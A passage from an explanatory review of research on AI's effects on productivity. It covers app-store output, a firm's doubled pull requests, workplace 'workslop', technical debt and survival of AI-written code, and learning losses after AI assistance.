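Released software may still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the main app stores and looked at their early ratings or downloads. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before the spring of 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. But total ratings or downloads for each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store where the researchers could measure them. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after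 three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them among so many others. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the data cover little more than a year of widespread agent use. They also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable even with few users.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

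Code review does not always limit how many pull requests a company merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

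AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after the developers began using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects, around 14% to 18%, and one of these could be due to chance.

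The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the researchers could not measure the added code's value to the company.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code, and the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% before the target to 84% by the end. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

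This limits what we can conclude from the doubling. A merged pull request used to mean that a colleague had probably read the code, but by April 2026 that was less certain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals would not reveal slower damage such as growing complexity. Spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

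### The AI companies' own figures

Two companies that build AI tools and use them heavily published very different accounts in October 2026. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

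Both accounts can be accurate because they measure opposite ends of the process. Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains and the lowest pass-through in lines of code. An index of model capability is much closer to a finished product, and it also depends on computing power and on researchers' choices about what to try. The figures come from different companies, so dividing one by the other would not give a rate of pass-through.

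Google's steady index is consistent with AI having helped, because progress might have slowed without AI if each advance is harder than the last. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

### What office workers did with the time they saved

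Office work often has no equivalent of a release to count, but the Microsoft Copilot trial by Dillon and colleagues gives some idea of how people used the hours they saved on email. Regular users handled email in fewer, longer blocks, which gave them about four more hours of uninterrupted time a week. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, found that workers with Copilot still replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat faster.

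Regular users seemed to finish documents 5% to 25% faster, but the number they wrote rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Time in meetings did not change, although summarising meetings was the most common use of the tool. The companion report suggests that workers may have moved more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings once AI made meetings more useful.

The researchers could see which programs people used and for how long, but not what they wrote. The saved hours may have gone into better documents, into work outside Microsoft's programs, or into rest. Teams also didn't have much chance to reorganise around the tool during the trial, since only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had access. Dillon and colleagues found few differences for workers who had more colleagues with Copilot, and they think larger changes would need time and a wider effort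 by the firm. They also cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where widespread use of chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

### When the reader bears the cost

A faster draft can take up more of someone else's time. If AI saves a manager 30 minutes on a memo but the longer, vaguer text takes each of 12 readers 3 more minutes, the readers lose 36 minutes in total, while the manager still sees a saving. Code usually has one or two reviewers, but a memo may have dozens of readers, and nobody records how long they take.

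In September 2025 BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States online in August and September. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and each case took an average of two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. Most often it came from colleagues at the same level, but 18% went from staff to their managers.

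BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since 4,000 × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. Averaged over all employees, the cost is roughly $74 a month each.

All of these numbers depend on respondents' memories of the previous month and their own judgement of what counted as workslop. Respondents may have blamed AI for poor work that a person wrote unaided, and they would not have noticed good work that a colleague wrote with AI. The survey also has no baseline from before AI, and Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees were producing bad memos and slides long before. When Fortune (2025) reported the results, it described the survey as still under way. BetterUp also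 has a commercial interest, because it presents its own training platform as part of the solution.

The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many people find some of their colleagues' AI-assisted work a burden, but weak evidence of how large that burden is. It cannot show whether recipients lose more time than senders save, because the researchers did not measure how much time senders saved. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to write with or without AI, then timing both the writers and the colleagues who have to act on the result.

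The extra work may also fall on people outside the organisation. Axios reports that health care providers complain about patients sending them long AI-generated reports that diagnose health problems from fitness-tracker data without any real medical basis. A patient can produce such a report in minutes, but a doctor has to read it to find out whether it contains anything important.

More writing can still benefit readers when they can ignore most of it. Demirer and colleagues cite Reimers and Waldfogel's study of books on Amazon, which found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Many of the new books found only a few readers each, but together those small audiences made the additional books valuable. Someone browsing for a book can easily skip the bad ones, whereas an employee usually has to deal with whatever a colleague or manager sends.

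### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Firms may need time to adjust. Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that reorganisation, training and better tools will soon make the gains visible, and that we may be in the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity falls after firms adopt a major new technology, because they are spending money and effort on changes that do not yet raise output, and then rises above its old level. Using census data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in American factories that adopted industrial AI, with the early losses concentrated in older businesses. But the technology was different, so the later gains in those factories do not guarantee similar gains in office work or programming.

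Software offers more direct support. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while newer agents can prepare an entire pull request, so Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as AI takes on later steps. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports the same expectation. Adjustment can also take months. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the larger gains came over the following months. A study that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of them. In the company's older code, though, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

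It is less clear how far AI can replace human reviewers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had already passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks. METR did not tell them where the code came from and asked them to judge it much as they normally would. They would have rejected many of the fixes. An AI reviewer can check more than tests can, so this does not show that AI review must fail. But a company that relies on AI review may merge faults that a person would have caught, and its count of merged pull requests will rise whether or not it does.

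## What happens to AI-assisted code after it is merged?

After a team merges a pull request, other people have to fix the code, extend it and work around it. Most research on this stage uses open-source projects, because their full history is public. Projects that adopt AI tools tend to accumulate more warnings and more complicated code. But in an experiment where programmers extended code that others had written with AI, researchers found no significant difference in time or quality. Studies of how soon people change AI-written code contradict one another, largely because they measure that time differently.

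### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. (This is a different study from the one of the company that doubled its pull requests.)

The researchers identified projects that used Cursor by looking for a file of written instructions for its AI, which a team can store alongside its code. The date the file first appears is a rough adoption date. In March 2025 the researchers found such files in 3,306 projects on GitHub. They kept the 806 that at least 10 users had bookmarked with a star, to leave out coursework, toy projects and spam. Most of these projects had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They were usually small, with a median of three contributors.

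Because early adopters may already be growing faster than other projects, He and colleagues used propensity score matching to find similar projects that had not adopted Cursor. For each of the main adoption months, they sampled up to 10,000 other projects and fitted a model to estimate how likely a project was to adopt Cursor that month. The model uses the project's age and its activity in each of the previous six months, which helps distinguish growing projects from shrinking ones that are equally active at the time. They then matched each adopter with the three non-adopters that had the closest estimated probability and the same main programming language. Adopters could share matches, and the comparison group had 1,380 projects.

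Finally, the researchers ran a difference-in-differences analysis. They fitted a model to all the months without Cursor, meaning every month for the 1,380 comparison projects and the months before adoption for the 806 adopters. They used the model to predict each adopter's outcome without Cursor, then subtracted that prediction from the actual outcome. The two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the parallel trends assumption more plausible but cannot prove it.

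| Measure | Average change after adoption | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +55% in the first month, +15% in the second, then no clear gain |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | stayed up |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | stayed up |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | no clear change |

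Static analysis tools check code without running it and flag likely bugs, security risks and awkward constructions. Some of their warnings are false alarms. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, for example because of conditions inside other conditions. The paper reports the rise in complexity as 25% in its discussion but 41.6% in its results table.

Both warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they rise when a team writes more code, even if the new code is as good as the old. In a further analysis that adjusted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. The 9% figure is therefore better than the 41.6% figure for judging whether code written with Cursor is more complex than other code. The larger figure still matters to the projects' maintainers, who have to deal with all of the code.

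### Whether the debt slowed later work

He et al. also tested whether warnings and complexity later slow a project down. Their second model predicts the lines a project adds next month from its complexity or warnings this month, while controlling for its size, its recent output and whether it has adopted Cursor. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a busy month produces both more lines and more complexity. They therefore use complexity from two and three months earlier to predict the current level. This works only if those older values are unrelated to whatever else is speeding up or slowing down the project now.

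With everything else equal, the estimated relationship is

lines added next month ∝ (complexity this month)^(−0.718)

If complexity doubles, lines added fall by 39%, because 2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61. If warnings double, lines added fall by about 33%, because the exponent is −0.588. The paper reports these falls as 64.5% and 50.3%, but those figures come from leaving out the minus signs.

The 41.6% rise in complexity would cut the number of lines added the next month by about 22%. In the same model, adopting Cursor multiplies lines added by about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain. The added complexity may have slowed these projects, but its effect is too small to explain why the gain was gone after two months. He et al. accept this, and think it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less.

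One result supports that explanation. In months when developers edited their Cursor instructions, and so were probably still using the tool, their projects did continue to add more code than expected. But somebody had to be working on the project to make those edits, so those months would probably have been busier than average anyway.

### What the configuration files can show

A Cursor file shows that at least one contributor set up the tool for a project, and roughly when. It does not show how many contributors used it or how often. People rarely delete the file, so it also does not show whether they stopped. Developers can also use Cursor without storing any instructions. The rises in warnings and complexity were larger when the researchers looked only at projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits, as we would expect if Cursor caused the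 rises.

The files also don't show whether developers used other AI tools. Developers in the comparison projects, and Cursor's adopters before they switched, may have used GitHub Copilot or pasted code from ChatGPT. The study therefore estimates the effect of visibly adopting Cursor compared with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included a good deal of AI use.

The study also covers early agents: Cursor released its agent mode in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, and the data end in August 2025. Open-source volunteers can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, and small projects often lack the compulsory reviews and testing that a company might have. He and colleagues expect that both the short-lived gains and the build-up of technical debt could look different inside firms.

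### Tracing problems to individual commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked at single commits, because a project-wide count of warnings cannot separate those that came from AI-written code from the rest. Some AI tools leave a trace in a project's history, such as an automated account or a line that names the tool as co-author. The researchers used these traces to collect 302,600 commits by five tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 projects. They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared on a line that the commit had changed.

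About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89% were code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain, such as unused variables or instructions that silently ignore every error. Another 6% were mistakes that could make the program fail, and 5% were security risks.

The researchers then checked whether each problem was still in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% remained. Some were fixed quickly. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In another project, Firecrawl, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

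Of the problems introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% were still there, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If teams cleaned up steadily, fewer of the older problems should remain, so perhaps teams fix most problems early or not at all. But the older problems came from earlier tools and partly from different projects, so this comparison does not show how the same set of problems changed over time.

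These counts are approximate. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about one in seven reported problems was a false alarm. A problem also counted as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

The larger gap is that the study doesn't compare AI-assisted code with code written by people. Liu and colleagues left this comparison out on purpose because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so commits without an AI label may still contain AI-written code. Without the comparison, we can't tell whether people would have introduced fewer problems in the same work, whether teams fix human mistakes any sooner, or whether a survival rate of 22.7% is better or worse than normal. Earlier research cited in the paper found that code smells in human-written code also tend to stay for a long time.

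The same applies to the comparison of problems added and removed. The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security risks as they fixed. That may be a weakness of the tools, or it may happen whenever a project grows, since new features bring new risks whoever writes them.

### Rework and the most active contributors

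AI could also create work for the people who check contributions. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, using the first release of GitHub Copilot. This was a June 2021 preview, open to a limited group of people, that officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. They compared Microsoft's open-source projects in those languages with its projects in seven others, such as Java and C#, from a year before the release to a year after.

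Projects in the supported languages received more code but also needed 2.4% more rework, which the researchers measured by counting the commits added to a pull request after its first submission. The most active quarter of contributors, whom the paper calls core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Contributors near the bottom of the activity ranking made 43.5% more commits.

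The rework that Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of technical debt took place before the code was merged, so it shows reviewers catching problems that might otherwise have become debt. It took up a small amount of people's time. We can't tell from it what happened to the code after it was merged.

The shift in who does what is more striking, but part of it may be a statistical effect. The researchers chose the core contributors for their unusually high activity before the release. People selected this way tend to become less active later even if nothing else changes, just as people selected for low activity tend to become more active. The paper's main equation has no separate term for how core contributors in the unsupported languages changed over the same months, so this tendency may explain some of the 19% fall, though not why the same people reviewed more.

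The researchers also could not see who had Copilot. They inferred it from the programming language, so anything else that affected Python and JavaScript projects differently from Java and C# projects after mid-2021 could look like an effect of Copilot. The tool was also an early autocomplete, far less capable than the agents developers use now. But the result fits with the longer review queues that researchers have since found in firms.

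### An experiment in extending other people's code

Warnings and complexity scores only indirectly measure how hard code will be to change, which is what teams care about. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The researchers published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

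In the first phase of the experiment, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants were each randomly assigned one of these finished programs and had to add another feature without AI. If code written with AI is harder to understand, the participants who received it should have taken longer or produced worse results.

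The researchers found no significant difference between AI-assisted and other code in how long the second group took, how much of the code their automatic tests covered, how productive they felt, or how their programs scored on CodeHealth, a measure that deducts points for at least 25 kinds of code smell. A further analysis suggested that any advantage of AI-assisted code in speed or quality was small and very uncertain. There was a hint of slightly better CodeHealth when the code's original developer was a habitual AI user. In the first phase, participants with AI had finished in 30.7% less time at the median, and there was no sign that this early gain made later work slower or the code worse.

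This is the only randomised evidence here on how AI-assisted code affects the next developer, but it has limits too. Only about half of the participants took part in the second phase. Many of them did not finish in one sitting, so the researchers largely replaced their recorded times with the participants' own estimates, and METR's trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. With so few participants and such noisy times, the study could have missed a moderate harm or benefit.

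Borg and colleagues also did not assign AI at random in the first phase. They gave it to people who already liked working with it, so that nobody would be tempted to break the rules. The second phase therefore compared code by AI enthusiasts using AI with code by other developers working without it. If the enthusiasts were better programmers, their skill could have hidden some harm caused by the tool. If they were worse, the tool may have helped more than it appears. The researchers partly addressed this problem by adjusting for how well each person knew Java.

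The experiment's results are compatible with those from the Cursor projects. Everyone in the experiment added the same feature, so nobody could use the time saved to build more. In the Cursor projects, much of the extra burden came from the amount of new code. An AI-assisted feature may be about as easy to extend as one written without AI, but a team that produces far more code still has more to maintain.

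Two other differences may matter. The experiment took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat window, whereas some of the Cursor projects used agents that edit many files at once. The experiment also involved only one handover, and adding a single feature may not be enough to reveal technical debt.

### How soon people change AI-written code

Another approach is to measure how long code stays in a project before someone changes or deletes it. GitClear, a company that analyses code, drew attention to this approach with its reports on churn, the share of lines that developers undo or update within two weeks of writing them. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found that churn rose as AI assistants spread, which raised the worry that AI-written code is disposable. But GitClear did not separate AI-written lines from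 human-written ones, so the rise could have come from either, or from a change in how people work.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the idea by tracking every line of code in 2,794 merged pull requests from 215 open-source projects until someone changed the line or 2025 ended. AI agents wrote about half of the pull requests. The study separated Devin, which developers can leave to do whole tasks, from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise more closely.

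Within two weeks of the merge, people had changed 8.3% of the lines from supervised agents, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 9.6% of human lines. For longer periods, the researchers used a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly two groups of lines change. If people change 1 in 1,000 untouched human lines each day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that they change 0.8 in 1,000 untouched AI-written lines. After 150 days at those rates, they would have changed 13.9% of the human lines and 11.3% of the AI-written ones. A ratio above 1 would mean that the AI-written lines changed sooner.

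The ratio was 0.76 for supervised agents, so their code lasted longer than human code in the same projects. It was 0.95 for Devin, too close to 1 to show a difference. Both figures weight every pull request equally. When the researchers weighted every line equally instead, neither group differed significantly from human code.

An example from their paper shows why weighting matters so much. A project has 100 pull requests by people. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever changes. The share of human code that has changed is 91% when counted by line but 1% when counted by pull request.

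### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues found that human commits were more likely than any agent's to keep all their lines over the first three weeks, though the differences were small. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 projects for a year and found that AI-written lines lasted about as long as human ones. Kraishan found that the answer depended on the agent.

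In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (November 2026) examined how much such disagreements are due to the studies' methods. They identified nine choices that researchers have to make in every study of this kind, and varied them using the data from their earlier paper.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a line | by its line number, or by following the line when it moves | with line numbers, only 36% of recorded changes were real, against 99% |
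| Files | keep or remove copied-in and machine-generated code | hazard ratios of about 0.4 with it, about 0.9 without |
| Unit | line, pull request or block of lines | Devin: 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| What counts as a change | any edit, or only edits to the code's structure | supervised agents, same projects: 0.81 (not significant) or 0.72 |
| Reason for a change | keyword rules or AI models | only keywords suggest that people change Devin's code for different reasons |
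| Comparison | across all projects, or within the same project | Devin: 0.90 or 1.06 |
| Margin of error | treat lines as independent, or group them by project | Devin's code changes sooner in 15 or 3 of 22 analyses |
| Follow-up | at least five or at least eight months | Devin: 0.90 or 1.70 |
| Who made the change | listed author only, or also AI co-authors | people make 88% or 84% of changes to AI-written code |

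Much of the variation in Devin's results comes from a single pull request. It added 36,537 lines to one project, and people changed only 5% of them. Those lines make up 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, so Devin's code looks durable when every line counts equally. Excluding the pull request raises the hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Requiring eight months of follow-up has a similar effect because the pull request is too recent to qualify.

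The margin of error matters because lines in the same project do not change independently. If a team reformats its code, thousands of lines change in a single event. Treating each line as separate evidence makes the margin of error far too narrow. Rahman and colleagues calculated that it would be about 50 times too narrow for Devin.

They then combined the choices in every way their data allowed, which gave 88 analyses, or specifications. The table below shows the results when they grouped lines by project.

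| Code and comparison | Lasts longer than human code | No clear difference | Changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, across projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, across projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, within projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Some of these results would arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled the author labels on the pull requests and repeated the analyses 500 times. Shuffled labels rarely produced as many "lasts longer" results as the supervised agents had, but often produced as many "changes sooner" results as Devin had. The evidence that supervised agents' code lasts longer is therefore fairly solid for these projects, although it comes mostly from Copilot.

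The data on Devin are too limited to show whether its code lasts as long as human code. None of the 22 analyses showed a clear difference, but only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, and with so few the researchers could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more in either direction.

The choice of method also affected the other teams' findings. When Rahman and colleagues applied the study designs of Popescu and colleagues and of Kraishan to their own data, most of the differences between agents and people disappeared once they compared code within the same project. Copilot was again the exception, as its code lasted longer than people's code under one of the two designs.

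Averages may be a poor guide for a particular team. In one project, people changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by humans. In another, they changed 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines. All the code dates from before August 2025, so the results may not hold for newer agents.

### Why people change it

A team may change merged code to fix a bug or add a feature, but only a bug fix suggests that something was wrong with the original code. Xia and Miller found that AI-written lines lasted about as long as human-written ones, but people changed them to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a pull request needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high if an agent had written it.

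Rahman and colleagues could not confirm this. When they applied Xia and Miller's approach to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 if keyword rules identified the fixes and 1.37 if AI models did. Neither differed significantly from 1. After they corrected for the AI models' mistakes, fixes made up about 24% of the commits that changed each group's code, whether supervised agents, Devin or people had written it.

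The 0.68 estimate does not refute Xia and Miller's finding, because the keyword rules behind it were poor. Their agreement with human judges scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, whereas Xia and Miller's own method scored 0.94 in a check of 100 commits. The AI models matched human judgments much better than the keywords did, and their estimate of 1.37 is in the same direction as Xia and Miller's 1.49. AI-written code may well need somewhat more bug fixes, but the evidence so far is inconsistent.

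People usually make the changes to AI-written code, whatever the reason for the change. They made 88% of the commits that changed such code, so agents in these projects had not taken over maintaining the code they wrote.

### Why code that survives may still be bad

Code can stay unchanged because it works well, but also because nobody has found the fault in it, nobody uses that part of the program, or it is so confusing that people prefer to leave it alone. In December 2024, for example, Devin added a web request to an open-source tool without setting a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server failed to respond. The line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version. Their study counts it as an unresolved security risk, but a study of code survival would count it as durable.

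Good code, on the other hand, may change often because people find it useful and keep adding to it. Survival can be misleading, as in the earlier example of a tax calculation pasted into five places. If a programmer updates only four copies, those four count as modified, and the faulty fifth counts as having survived.

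## Can people do the work alone once the assistant is taken away?

To test whether people can do the work alone, researchers let them work with an AI assistant, often for an hour or less, and then give them similar work or questions without it. In some experiments, people who had AI then do worse than people who never had it. In others, they do as well or better. The leading explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and learn little when AI does it for them. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but much of it comes from comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways and who may have differed from the start.

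### Practice problems with an assistant

In the best-known trial, nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with no AI (Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Both tutors used GPT-4. One worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would solve a problem on request, while the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions.

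According to Fan's summary, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than students without AI on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took without AI. These are relative differences, so if the students without AI averaged 50 points on the exam, those with the ordinary version would have averaged about 41. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from those of students who had practised without AI.

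Hints therefore seem to have prevented most or all of the loss. But students who had them did no better in the exam than students without AI, despite doing far better in practice. A teacher who judged by practice scores would have ranked the students without AI last, although no group did better in the exam.

Adults can show a similar loss after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online for three trials. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which the researchers had given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 11 or 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.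 The other trial followed the same plan with reading comprehension questions.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the repeat trial.

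The original trial probably overstates the loss. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all. But people with AI could reach 3 by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the people left in the group without AI were probably better at fractions than those left in the other group.

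In the repeat trial, Liu and colleagues decided whom to exclude using a short test given before the AI became available. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did, to control for any distraction from the change of screen. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points (0.45 SD) to 6 (0.20 SD), and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

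### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a program run several operations at once. Most had at least four years of experience, but none had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution.

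They then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding bugs. The AI group scored about 50% and the other group about 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a loss of about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

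The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, although everyone in it completed the second task in time and four people in the other group did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved.

Screen recordings suggest why the programmers without AI learned more. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing them required learning an idea that the quiz tested. The gap between the groups was also largest on questions about finding bugs, as research on desirable difficulties would predict. That gap matters at work because people who review AI-written code need to find its bugs. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much people would remember later.

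### How long people study

Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested participants after a much longer delay. In the study, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI. They were randomly assigned to a group that could use ChatGPT or one that could use only traditional sources, such as textbooks and web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

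The ChatGPT users had also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours against 5.8 for the other students. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. This adjustment is only a rough guide. Students reported their own hours, and ChatGPT was probably the reason some of them studied less, so a student who spent three hours with it may not be comparable to one who spent three hours without it.

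The experiment has other weaknesses. Students weren't tested right after the presentations, so we can't tell whether the ChatGPT users forgot more or had learned less in the first place. The paper includes curves that show them forgetting faster, but these are based on the assumption that both groups began at 100%. Each student prepared one topic but was tested on all of them, which makes the difference in scores harder to interpret. Nobody checked whether the traditional group had avoided AI.

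In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) kept study time nearly equal and found a gain. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did. Most students in both groups used the full 35 minutes. Everyone took a test without AI right afterwards, and nearly all came back about a week later for another test and essay they had not expected.

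On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group's 50.0%. These gains were 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, though the July 2026 version of the paper gives 0.27 for the first. Students therefore kept three quarters of the gain in standard deviations but only about half in percentage points, because scores on the later test were less spread out. The later gain narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

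Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during that test, for example by looking things up, and the gain falls to 0.15 SD without those who admitted it. Nobody broke the rules in the later session, so its result is more trustworthy, though less precise. The AI group's unaided essays a week later were likewise better, by 0.24 SD, though this could also be due to chance.

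Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The session had a fixed length, so they could use the time AI saved on the essay to learn about the topic. The students in Brazil, by contrast, could stop when their presentation was ready. People may therefore learn more per hour with an assistant but still end up knowing less if they stop sooner.

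Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues that fits this account. Among Chinese secondary school students, the drop in exam scores associated with AI use was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as students without AI got the same scores as those students.

The gain at Middlebury is consistent with other research. Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But they point out that many experiments test tools built for teaching, which often avoid giving direct answers, so an average across experiments may be a poor guide to the effects of ordinary chatbots.

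Students who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured gain. The students allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close to the measured gain.

### Doing work beyond one's training

At work, people often use AI to finish a job they could not do alone, and any learning is a by-product. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, studied this at Boston Consulting Group, which also took part in the "jagged frontier" experiment. They asked consultants to do data science tasks that the firm would normally give to a specialist. One group had GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The other had 20 minutes of training in using resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

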